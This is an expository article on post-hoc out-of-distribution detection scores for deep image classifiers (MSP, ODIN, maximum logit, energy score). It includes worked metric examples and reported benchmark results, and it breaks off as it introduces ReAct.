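# Post-hoc out-of-distribution scores for deep classifiers and their failures on near-distribution inputs

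## Scoring unfamiliar inputs with a trained classifier

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even a picture that belongs to none of them. A food classifier that receives a selfie will name a dish. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to identify such inputs so that the system can withhold its answer or hand the case to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the survey that gives the food example, dates the term to 2017. It attributes the problem to the closed-world assumption that every future input will be in-distribution (ID), meaning drawn from the same distribution and belonging to the same classes as the training data. Classifiers are usually built on this assumption, but nothing enforces it once they are in use.

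A post-hoc score is a number computed from an already trained classifier to rank inputs from familiar to unfamiliar. Some other remedies change how the classifier learns, but post-hoc scores require no retraining. Their appeal is mostly practical, because retraining a system in production can cost more than its owner will pay.

AI-safety researchers took up the problem in 2016, largely because a model can fail on unfamiliar inputs without any warning. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a cleaning robot that meets its first office pet and washes it with soap, and speech recognisers that get noisy recordings wrong with high confidence. They wanted a model to perform well often on new data, and to detect when it was performing badly so that it could act cautiously or ask a human. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, an agenda from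 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) listed what they considered the same technical challenge as "inductive ambiguity identification", which means detecting cases that the training data leave under-determined and querying the user about them. They illustrated it with an old parable about an army network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. A Soviet tank under clouds is a known class in unfamiliar weather, so the problem is not limited to new classes. Taylor and colleagues also set a stricter standard than the metrics below. They had in mind guarantees such as no significant mistakes after a certain period, and they judged prediction sets that contain the right answer 95% of the time insufficient.

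### From an image to ten probabilities

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A network for CIFAR-10 receives an image x as 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colours). Its layers turn these step by step into a shorter vector h(x), the penultimate features, which has 512 entries in ResNet-18, a small network common in this research. The last layer multiplies h(x) by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of offsets b:

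z = W h(x) + b

The result is a list of ten raw class scores, the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. For class k,

p(k | x) = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

Suppose a photograph produces a logit of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are about 403 for cat, 55 for dog and 1 for each of the rest. Dividing each by their sum, about 466, gives a probability of 0.87 for cat, 0.12 for dog and about 0.002 for each of the others, so the classifier predicts "cat".

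The ten probabilities always add up to 1, and there is no class for "none of these", so the classifier divides the probability for a picture of an apple among airplane, bird, cat and the other classes. The 0.87 can mean at best that *if* the picture shows one of the ten classes, it probably shows a cat. Everything after h(x) depends on h(x) alone. If an apple and a frog produced the same 512 features, they would get the same logits and probabilities, and no score computed from the penultimate features or anything later could tell them apart.

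### The score and the threshold

A scoring function s takes a test input, the trained network and sometimes the training data, and returns a single number. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) uses this general form. The well-known scores differ mainly in which part of the network they use. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the ten probabilities, 0.87 in the example. The energy score is computed from the logits, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far h(x) lies from the features of the training images.

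Let higher scores mean more familiar inputs. The decision rule then needs one more ingredient, a threshold τ:

- if s(x) ≥ τ, accept x as ID and report the predicted class;
- if s(x) < τ, reject x as OOD and raise an alarm.

Operators can set τ from ID data alone, which is useful because they don't know in advance what the unfamiliar images will be. For example, they can score 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs that the network never trained on and place τ just above the fiftieth-lowest score. The rule then accepts 950 of the 1,000, or 95%. This procedure gives no information about how many unfamiliar images will pass.

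An input can be familiar and still be misclassified. The photograph with 0.87 for cat may show a dog, even if a score correctly marks it as familiar. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses one score and threshold to decide whether an input is ID, and another to decide whether the predicted label can be trusted if it is. A prediction is accepted only if it passes both. Research has mostly separated these questions less usefully. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) found largely separate fields with separate test protocols, although all claimed the same goal of catching a classifier's failures in real use.

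### New classes and new appearances

"Different distribution" can mean at least two things. Yang and colleagues write the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but the set of labels stays the same, for example when the dogs in the images are blurred or drawn as cartoons. Under semantic shift, the classes change, and P(X) changes along with P(Y) because new classes generally look different.

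Without further qualification, "OOD" means an input from none of the training classes, because most work on OOD detection looks for semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a widely used benchmark, likewise counts a blurred dog as in-distribution (ID) for a CIFAR-10 classifier, since the classifier should still label it a dog. This is a convention with exceptions. A classifier for medical images, for example, may have to refuse any scan that departs from its training data, including a blurred one. Yang and colleagues therefore also offer a looser definition, in which OOD inputs are those to which a model cannot generalise, or to which its designers do not want it to.

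Zhang and colleagues found no exact definition of an OOD distribution in earlier work, so they supplied one. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for any fraction below 1, some region contains more than that fraction of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. Their example is a car image, which is OOD for a dataset of animals. The definition applies to pairs of image and label, so a photograph of a wolf with the label "wolf" has zero probability under CIFAR-10, however much the wolf looks like a dog. But the detector receives only the photograph, so an input can be clearly OOD by the definition and still be very hard to recognise as OOD from its pixels.

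Researchers distinguish near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, from far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from them. The usual near-OOD test for a CIFAR-10 classifier is CIFAR-100, a related dataset of equally small photographs in a hundred other classes, such as apples, bottles and wolves. A common far-OOD test is SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street-view pictures. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near-OOD data as differing from ID data only semantically, and far-OOD data as also having an obvious covariate shift. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still classes CIFAR-100 as near-OOD and SVHN as far-OOD.

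A good far-OOD result does not show whether a score detects unfamiliar content or only unfamiliar appearance. If the house numbers in SVHN differ from CIFAR-10 images in both, a score could flag them on appearance alone. That score might still do badly on wolves, and it might reject blurred dogs that the classifier could have labelled correctly.

Three tasks are similar to OOD detection. Error detection, or failure prediction, is the task of judging whether the predicted class is right for an input that belongs to a known class. For a classifier trained on cats and dogs, this includes a dog mistaken for a cat but not a picture of an apple. Anomaly detection treats all the training data as normal, without needing to sort it into classes. Open-set recognition, like OOD detection, requires a system to classify inputs from known classes and reject those from new ones. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution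 Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) consider the boundary between these two tasks effectively gone, since they differed mainly in how researchers built the benchmarks.

### AUROC and FPR@95 by hand

Suppose a score gives four ID images the values 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three OOD images the values 0.97, 0.70 and 0.50. How well does it separate the two groups?

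The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) evaluates a score without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image has a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD image. There are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs to check.

| ID score | OOD scores below it | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.97, 0.70, 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.70, 0.50 | 2 |
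| 0.90 | 0.70, 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 |

Eight of the twelve pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/12, or about 67%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) explains that a score that ranks at random gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%.

The long name comes from a graph that plots the share of ID images accepted (the true positive rate) against the share of OOD images accepted (the false positive rate) as τ decreases. In the example, the curve has a height of 0.25 over the first third of the horizontal axis, 0.75 over the second and 1 over the last. The area under the curve is the average of these heights, which is again 2/3.

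An operator, however, has to pick one threshold. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the rule accepts when τ is set to accept 95% of ID inputs; lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN score, reports this metric. With only four ID images, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so τ has to drop to 0.60. Two of the three OOD images, scoring 0.97 and 0.70, then pass. Without the ID image at 0.60, τ could stay at 0.90 and only one OOD image would pass.

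FPR@95 can change while AUROC stays the same. If the OOD scores stay as they are but the ID scores become 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.90, each ID image scores higher than two of the three OOD images, and the AUROC is still 8/12. But τ can now be set to 0.90, so only one of the three OOD images passes instead of two. AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas FPR@95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID images, which determine the threshold when a rule must accept nearly all legitimate inputs.

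Papers differ in which class they treat as positive and in which direction the score runs. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class and let higher scores mean *less* familiar. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that flipping the sign of the score and swapping the two classes leaves AUROC unchanged. FPR@95, however, becomes the share of ID inputs that the rule rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the first example, catching all three OOD images requires a threshold above 0.97, which rejects three of the four ID images. The same seven scores therefore give an FPR@95 of 67% with ID as the positive class and 75% with OOD as the positive class, so anyone comparing FPR@95 across papers should check which convention each one uses.

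### What a metric means in use

Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are. Someone who has to answer the alarms will care about that a great deal.

If a system receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of them OOD, and its score has an FPR@95 of 60%, the rule accepts 95% of the 9,900 ID inputs and rejects the other 495. It accepts 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and rejects the other 40.

| | Accepted | Rejected (alarm) | Total |
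| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID inputs | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| OOD inputs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 9,465 | 535 | 10,000 |

The system raises 535 alarms, of which 40 are correct and 495 are false, so about one alarm in thirteen flags a real OOD input. Rejecting the flagged inputs modestly lowers the share of OOD inputs among the accepted ones, from 1% to roughly 0.6%.

Tests often use a very different mix. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of scenes, about two thirds of the images were OOD. With that mix, the score from the table, unchanged, would be right in about 94% of its alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel recognized this problem and reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) alongside AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, so it depends on the mix. An AUPR therefore applies only to the mix in its test set,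 and an operator with 1% OOD traffic would have to recalculate it.

Even a better score that caught all 100 OOD inputs would leave the 495 false alarms, about five for each OOD input caught, because the threshold accepts only 95% of ID inputs. To reduce them, the operator has to lower τ. Accepting 99% of ID inputs would leave 99 false alarms, but more OOD inputs might then pass, and FPR@95 does not show how many.

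## Maximum softmax probability and ODIN

The simplest post-hoc score is maximum softmax probability (MSP), which the classifier computes anyway:

MSP(x) = maxₖ p(k | x)

The maximum softmax probability for the cat photograph in the earlier example is 0.87. The score needs no training data, and its only setting is the threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a baseline that they hoped other researchers would beat. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) still called it a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to surpass.

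### Tests on images, text and speech

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on two tasks, one of which was error detection. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 5% of the test images, and MSP separated correct predictions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 93%. The AUROC was 97% for an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier and 87% for a CIFAR-100 network, which made far more mistakes.

For the other task, OOD detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel used images and texts from other datasets, topics held out of training, random noise, and recordings mixed with background noise as unfamiliar inputs. The models were image classifiers, a sentiment classifier for film reviews, several topic classifiers, a part-of-speech tagger, and a speech recogniser. The table gives some of their results.

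| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC (%) | Mean MSP on the unfamiliar inputs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits | Typeface characters | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91 | 56 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95 | 62 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 75 | 65 |
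| 40 Reuters news topics | 12 other Reuters topics | 95 | 47 |
| Wall Street Journal text | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
| Wall Street Journal text | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |
| English speech | The same speech with street noise | 100 | 52 |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85 | 64 |

The result for weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel marked as unusually close to the training text, is by far the worst. Closeness probably also explains the 75% for newsgroups, but MSP separated the held-out Reuters topics well even though they came from the same source as the training topics.

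These tests mix two kinds of shift. In the previous section's terms, the product reviews, weblogs and speech over street noise show covariate shift, because the classifier's labels still apply. A review is still positive or negative, and a word in a weblog is still a noun or a verb. The typeface characters, scenes and held-out topics contain new classes. A good average over the whole table is therefore rather weak evidence that the method detects new classes.

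In the speech test, Hendrycks and Gimpel had to leave out the logit for the "blank" symbol before computing the softmax probabilities for MSP. This was because the recogniser outputs blanks with high confidence at most moments, whatever the recording contains.

### Why a confident answer can still rank low

The last column of the table shows why Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading MSP as confidence. Their digit classifier gave random noise a mean top probability of 91%. If that were its confidence, the classifier would be almost sure which digit the noise was.

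They blamed the exponential in the softmax. It grows so fast that small changes in the logits produce large changes in the probabilities, and the probabilities are rarely close to even. In the running example, raising the cat logit from 6 to 8 takes the probability of "cat" from 0.87 to 0.98.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, gave a more basic reason, which is that the class probabilities only hold if the input is ID:

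p(k | ID, x) = p(k, ID | x) / p(ID | x)

Suppose an image has a 10% chance of being in-distribution (ID) and a 9% chance of being both ID and a cat. Given that the image is ID, the probability of "cat" is then 0.09 / 0.10, or 0.9. A classifier can therefore correctly output 0.9 for "cat" on an image that is probably not a cat.

The top probability can rank inputs well even when it is not believable as a probability. An AUROC of 90% for digits against noise means that, in a random pair of one digit and one noise input, the digit has the higher top probability nine times out of ten. The noise inputs averaged about 91%, but most digits scored even higher, so a threshold can exploit the difference.

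The ranking depends on the classifier being less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which isn't always the case. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an exception in a second, simpler speech network, whose error rate was about 30% with or without background noise. MSP's AUROC averaged only 80% on noisy and Chinese speech, and it was 68% for restaurant noise. A module they added and trained to tell clean recordings from artificially noised ones averaged 97% on the same tests. The network's internal features therefore contained evidence that the recordings were unusual, but the top probability didn't reflect it because the network was about as confident as on ordinary recordings.

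### The three steps of ODIN

Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant introduced ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks) in 2017, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN still uses the top probability as its score, but is meant to push the scores of ID and OOD images further apart. It has two settings, a temperature T and a nudge size ε.

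1. Divide every logit by T before applying the softmax, which gives p(k | x; T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). Let ŷ be the class with the highest probability.
2. Nudge the image so that this highest probability rises: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p(ŷ | x; T)). The gradient ∇ₓ gives, for each of the 3,072 input numbers, the direction in which a small change would raise the probability. Every number moves by exactly ε in its own direction.
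3. Run the nudged image x̃ through the network, divide the new logits by T again, and take the largest probability as the score.

The class label still comes from the original image, so ODIN does not change the classifier's accuracy. It requires more computation than MSP because each image needs two forward passes and one backward pass for the gradient.

### What a large temperature measures

Temperature scaling is older than ODIN and is usually used for calibration, which means adjusting a classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right. As *Neural Clamping* (2022) explains, one temperature T applies to all classes, and practitioners fit it by maximising the likelihood of the correct labels. The predicted class stays the same because dividing all logits by a positive T preserves their order.

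Calibration uses mild temperatures, but ODIN usually uses 1,000, which makes the probabilities almost equal. In the running example, with logits of 6, 4 and eight zeros, the top probability is 0.1005, while an even split would give 0.1. Salehi and colleagues note that such a number may no longer be meaningful as a confidence. It can still be used to rank images, and a short derivation shows what determines the ranking.

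For a number u close to zero, exp(u) is approximately 1 + u. When T is large, every zₖ/T is close to zero. With K classes, largest logit zₘₐₓ and mean logit z̄, the top probability becomes

p(ŷ | x; T) ≈ (1 + zₘₐₓ/T) / (K + K z̄/T) ≈ (1/K) (1 + (zₘₐₓ − z̄)/T)

K and T are the same for every image, so images are ranked only by zₘₐₓ − z̄, the gap between the largest logit and the mean. In the example the mean is 1 and the gap is 5, which gives (1/10)(1 + 5/1000) = 0.1005, as before. Liang and colleagues used the average distance from the top logit to each of the others, which is the same gap multiplied by K/(K − 1) and so ranks images identically.

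MSP depends mostly on how far the top logit is above the next highest logits. Two invented images, scored by a ten-class classifier, illustrate this. Image A is a dog that looks a bit like a cat, with logits of 9 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for the rest. Image B is something unfamiliar that weakly activates one class, with one logit of 4 and nine of 0.

| | Image A (9, 8, eight zeros) | Image B (4, nine zeros) |
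| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP (T = 1) | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Top probability at T = 2 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Top probability at T = 1,000 | 0.10073 | 0.10036 |
| Largest logit minus mean logit | 7.3 | 3.6 |

MSP ranks the unfamiliar image above the dog image because the dog image's cat logit is close to its dog logit. With a large T, one close logit has little effect on the score, and the dog image ranks higher. In this example, even T = 2 is enough to reverse the order.

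Liang and colleagues saw this pattern in a real network. A dog photograph from CIFAR-10 produced high logits for both dog and cat, and much lower ones for classes such as truck. An OOD image produced one large logit and similar values for the rest. They reasoned that each known class shares features with only some of the others, so the remaining logits for an ID image tend to be spread out. At moderate temperatures the approximation has a further term that lowers the score: the average squared distance of the other logits from the top one, divided by 2T. ID images tended to have larger squared distances than OOD images with the same average gap, so this term lowered their scores more. Raising T shrinks the term, but increases beyond about T = 100 improved detection little. Liang and colleagues proved that, without the nudge, the detection error settles at a constant as T grows.

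### Why the nudge was supposed to favour ID images

Earlier researchers fooled classifiers by changing each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the probability of the correct class. ODIN reverses this attack by shifting the pixels to raise the probability of whatever class the network already predicts, so it needs no correct label.

Raising the score of every image would achieve nothing if all the scores rose equally. For a small ε, the increase is approximately

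log p(ŷ | x̃; T) ≈ log p(ŷ | x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log p(ŷ | x; T)‖₁

The last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient over all the input numbers, so an image gains more when the network is more sensitive to tiny changes in it. At a large T, the same nudge increases the logit gap by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gap's own gradient. Suppose two images both have a gap of 5, but this sum is 1,000 for one and 200 for the other. With ε = 0.0014, the gaps become 6.4 and 5.28.

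Liang and colleagues found, as hoped, that CIFAR-10 images had larger gradient sums than most of the OOD images, even among images with the same softmax score. They pointed to the earlier work on attacks, which had found that small changes to ID images can move the softmax score a lot. But they observed this pattern on particular networks and datasets, and it need not hold in general. On one of their test sets, patches cropped from photographs of scenes, the tuning procedure chose a nudge of zero for all three of their CIFAR-10 networks. If the nudge is too large, the approximation breaks down and detection gets worse.

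Later methods have borrowed input perturbation for other purposes. *AdaSCALE* (2025), for example, changes only a few pixels and measures how the network's strongest activations shift.

### The original ODIN results

For their main result, Liang and colleagues trained DenseNet-BC-100, a 100-layer network, on CIFAR-10. The OOD images were small patches cropped from TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. ODIN reduced the FPR@95 from MSP's 34.7% to 4.3%. MSP's AUROC on this pair was already 95.3%, which looks nearly perfect even though MSP accepted about a third of the OOD images at the FPR@95 threshold.

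For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues chose T and ε by setting aside 1,000 images, trying ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 nudge sizes from 0 to 0.004, and keeping the combination with the lowest FPR@95. These images came from the same source as the test images, and an operator would not normally have such images in advance. For the headline pair of datasets, the search selected T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that nudge is about a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

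Other networks and other datasets gave quite different gains.

| Network | Trained on | OOD images | FPR@95, MSP → ODIN (%) | AUROC, MSP → ODIN (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-BC-100 | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet patches | 34.7 → 4.3 | 95.3 → 99.1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet patches | 38.9 → 23.4 | 92.9 → 94.2 |
| Wide ResNet-40-4 | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet patches | 49.8 → 36.7 | 87.3 → 89.3 |
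| DenseNet-BC-100 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet patches | 67.8 → 17.3 | 83.0 → 97.1 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1 → 47.2 | 89.0 → 89.8 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8 → 81.4 | 76.1 → 76.7 |
| DenseNet-BC-100 | 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1 → 81.1 | 76.6 → 77.8 |

On the same pair of datasets, the gain was about 30 points of FPR@95 for the DenseNet and 13 to 16 for the two Wide ResNets. Most of the gain disappeared on the near-OOD tests, where the new classes came from CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10. In the last row, the search selected T = 1 and an input perturbation of 0.0002, which is nearly plain MSP. Liang and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a red pepper, from one of the 20 unseen classes, and an apple, from one of the 80 known ones. The network's logits for the two images were quite similar, so temperature scaling could not separate them.

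It is also unclear whether temperature scaling or input perturbation contributes more to ODIN's gains. Salehi and colleagues judge that temperature generally matters more. The results on cropped scenes support them, since temperature scaling alone cut FPR@95 for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet from 39.3% to 8.7%. The results on Gaussian noise favor perturbation. With a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, MSP accepted 95.4% of the noise images, about as many as a random score would, while ODIN accepted 0.2%. The search had picked T = 1 for this test, so the whole improvement came from the perturbation.

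ODIN also kept some of MSP's tendency to score difficult images as unfamiliar. When Liang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 images, the DenseNet classified 98.5% of the accepted images correctly but only about 82% of the rejected ones.

Hsu and colleagues later removed the need for OOD images when tuning ODIN. They fixed T at 1,000, tried six nudge sizes, and kept the one that gave held-out ID images the highest total score. They reasoned that a nudge that raises ID scores a lot should also separate them from OOD scores.

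The 2017 numbers are mainly of historical interest. When Zhang and colleagues reran the scores under a common protocol, ODIN did worse than MSP on near-OOD inputs in all four of their standard benchmarks, while MSP with a mild calibration temperature did slightly better than plain MSP.

### A constant that cancels

Adding the same number c to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged at any temperature:

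exp((zₖ + c)/T) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + c)/T) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Adding a constant c to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because the factor exp(c/T) cancels between the numerator and every term of the denominator. The gap between the largest logit and the mean also stays the same, because both rise by c. An image with logits of 6, 4 and eight zeros therefore gets the same MSP, and the same top probability at T = 1,000, as an image with logits of 16, 14 and eight tens.

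ODIN's input perturbation can give different scores to two images whose logits differ only by a constant c added to every class, because their gradients may differ. But the perturbation does not recover c, since the gradient is computed from the softmax probability, where c has already cancelled. If a network tends to produce higher logits overall for familiar images, MSP and ODIN lose that information, whereas the energy score keeps it.

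## Maximum logit, energy and activation shaping

The simplest score that keeps the constant c is the largest logit, taken before the softmax:

MaxLogit(x) = maxₖ zₖ

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit score because MSP works poorly when many classes look alike. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, includes dozens of dog breeds. A clear photograph of a husky can produce high logits for several of them, and the softmax then splits the probability among the breeds. MSP falls even though the image is familiar, while the largest logit stays high. In the earlier example, MSP ranked an unfamiliar image above a cat-like dog. The largest logit ranks them correctly, since it is 9 for the dog and 4 for the unfamiliar image.

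Replacing MSP with the largest logit made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the average AUROC was 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for the largest logit. It mattered more for a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, where the average AUROC over five OOD datasets rose from 76% to 86%. Much of that gain came from artificial inputs. On computer-generated blobs the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%, but on photographs of scenes from other categories, the test closest to the training data, it rose only from 61% to 64%, and the FPR@95 stayed near 90%.

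The largest logit also suits classifiers that can assign several labels, such as "person" and "bicycle", to one picture. Their class probabilities need not add up to 1, so MSP has no natural meaning. On MS-COCO, a multi-label dataset, the largest logit reached an AUROC of 90%, while MSP, computed by applying a softmax to the logits, scored almost 20 points lower.

### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits:

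S(x) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The name comes from physics, where the negative of this quantity is a free energy. Familiar inputs are supposed to have low energy, so Liu and colleagues flipped the sign so that a higher score indicates a more familiar input. The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax. In the running example, with logits of 6, 4 and eight zeros, that sum is about 466 and the energy score is 6.14. The score always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K, so it is a smoothed version of the maximum.

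MSP is exp(zₘₐₓ) divided by the same sum, so its logarithm is

log MSP(x) = zₘₐₓ − S(x)

Taking the logarithm of MSP does not change the ranking, so MSP ranks images by the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp of the logits, either of which could serve as a score by itself. Two sets of logits for a three-class classifier show what the subtraction can remove.

| Logits | MSP | Largest logit | Energy score |
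| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 5, 5 | 0.987 | 10 | 10.01 |
| 6, 1, 1 | 0.987 | 6 | 6.01 |

The second row is the first with 4 subtracted from every logit. Liu and colleagues observed that the largest logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of the evidence. In their example, the same network gave a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN house number top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

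### The claimed link to density

Liu and colleagues also made a theoretical claim, that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. If so, a low score would mean that images like this one were rare in the training data. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write out the steps:

1. Treat exp(zₖ) as an unnormalised joint probability of the image and class k, so that p(x, k) = exp(zₖ)/Z, where the constant Z makes everything add up to 1.
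2. Sum over the classes, which gives p(x) = exp(S(x))/Z.
3. Take logarithms, which gives log p(x) = S(x) − log Z.

Z is the same for every image, so ranking images by S(x) gives the same order as ranking them by p(x). The algebra is right, but step 1 assumes a density defined by the logits. Whether that density resembles the one that produced the training images depends on how the network learned.

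Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for an image of class y is −log p(y | x), or S(x) − z_y. Adding an image-dependent number g(x) to all of an image's logits leaves the softmax and the loss unchanged but raises the energy score by g(x). With g(x) = −S(x), every image would have an energy score of zero and the AUROC would be 50%, although the classifier's accuracy would not change. Other choices of g could produce any ranking of the images. Cross-entropy fits the probability of the class given the image and does not constrain the probability of the image.

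Liu and colleagues had an argument that training nonetheless lowers the energy of ID inputs. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and the correct logit dominates the sum. This can be made precise by treating the logits as free to move. A gradient step of size η raises z_y by η(1 − p_y) and lowers every other zₖ by ηpₖ, where pₖ is the current probability of class k. To first order the energy score changes by

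η (p_y − Σₖ pₖ²)

If the correct class already has the highest probability, the factor in brackets is never negative, because Σₖ pₖ² cannot exceed the largest probability. In the running example, with 0.87 for cat and 0.12 for dog, the factor is about +0.10 if the picture shows a cat. If it shows a dog, the factor is about −0.64, and the step makes the training image look less familiar. So the argument holds for images that the network classifies correctly, which are most of them by the end of training. The bigger gap in the argument is that the loss never includes OOD images, so a change that raises the scores of ID images might raise the scores of everything else too.

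Some evidence also suggests that density is not the explanation. Liu and colleagues compared their energy score with JEM, a classifier also trained to fit the density of the images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, the AUROC was 67% for JEM's density estimate, 89% for its MSP and 91% for the energy score of an ordinary classifier. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the figures were 67%, 87% and 87%. JEM was much worse at detection with its density estimate than with its MSP. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that densities from deep generative models are unreliable for this task.

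### Why the score works anyway

In practice, the optimiser probably keeps g(x) from being arbitrary. In the training step above, the rise in z_y exactly equals the total fall in the other logits, so the mean logit does not move. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the K rows of the last layer's weight matrix W also always sum to zero, so the average row keeps its small random starting value. The usual weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls that average towards zero. The mean logit should therefore stay close to a constant for both familiar and unfamiliar images.

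*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports roughly this pattern in real data. ID and OOD images often had similar mean logits, but OOD images had a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. The paper's score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the largest logit and the rest. At a very large temperature, ODIN's top probability ranks images by this same gap if the inputs aren't perturbed.

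A pair like (10, 5, 5) and (6, 1, 1), with means of 6.7 and 2.7, should then be uncommon. The energy score's advantage over MSP more likely comes from cases like the cat-like dog, where a close runner-up lowers MSP but barely changes the energy.

Liu and colleagues also defined a temperature-scaled version of the score, T log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T), and found that FPR@95 got worse as T rose from 1 to 1,000. For large T, this score is approximately the mean logit plus T log K, which is the same for every image. If the mean logit hardly differs between ID and OOD images, the score should separate them poorly at large T, which makes T = 1 the natural choice.

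For their main test, Liu and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over six OOD datasets of textures, house numbers and scenes.

| Score | CIFAR-10: FPR@95 / AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100: FPR@95 / AUROC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 51.0 / 90.9 | 80.4 / 75.5 |
| ODIN | 35.7 / 91.1 | 74.6 / 77.4 |
| Energy | 33.0 / 91.9 | 73.6 / 79.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.1 / 93.3 | 54.0 / 84.1 |

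The energy score lowered FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 by 18 points, which became the headline result, but it raised AUROC by only one point. On two of the six datasets, FPR@95 improved while AUROC worsened. For textures, FPR@95 fell from 59.3% to 52.8% and AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. House numbers showed the same pattern with smaller changes. These are far-OOD results from 2020. The energy score also had no settings to tune, which probably contributed as much to its popularity as the results did. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on outlier examples to widen the energy gap, but this is a training method, not a post-hoc one.

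### ReAct: clipping large activations

Later methods kept the energy score but altered the penultimate features h(x) before computing it. Each entry of h(x) is an activation, the output of one unit. In ResNet-50, h(x) has 2,048 activations, and none is negative because ReLU sets negative values to zero.

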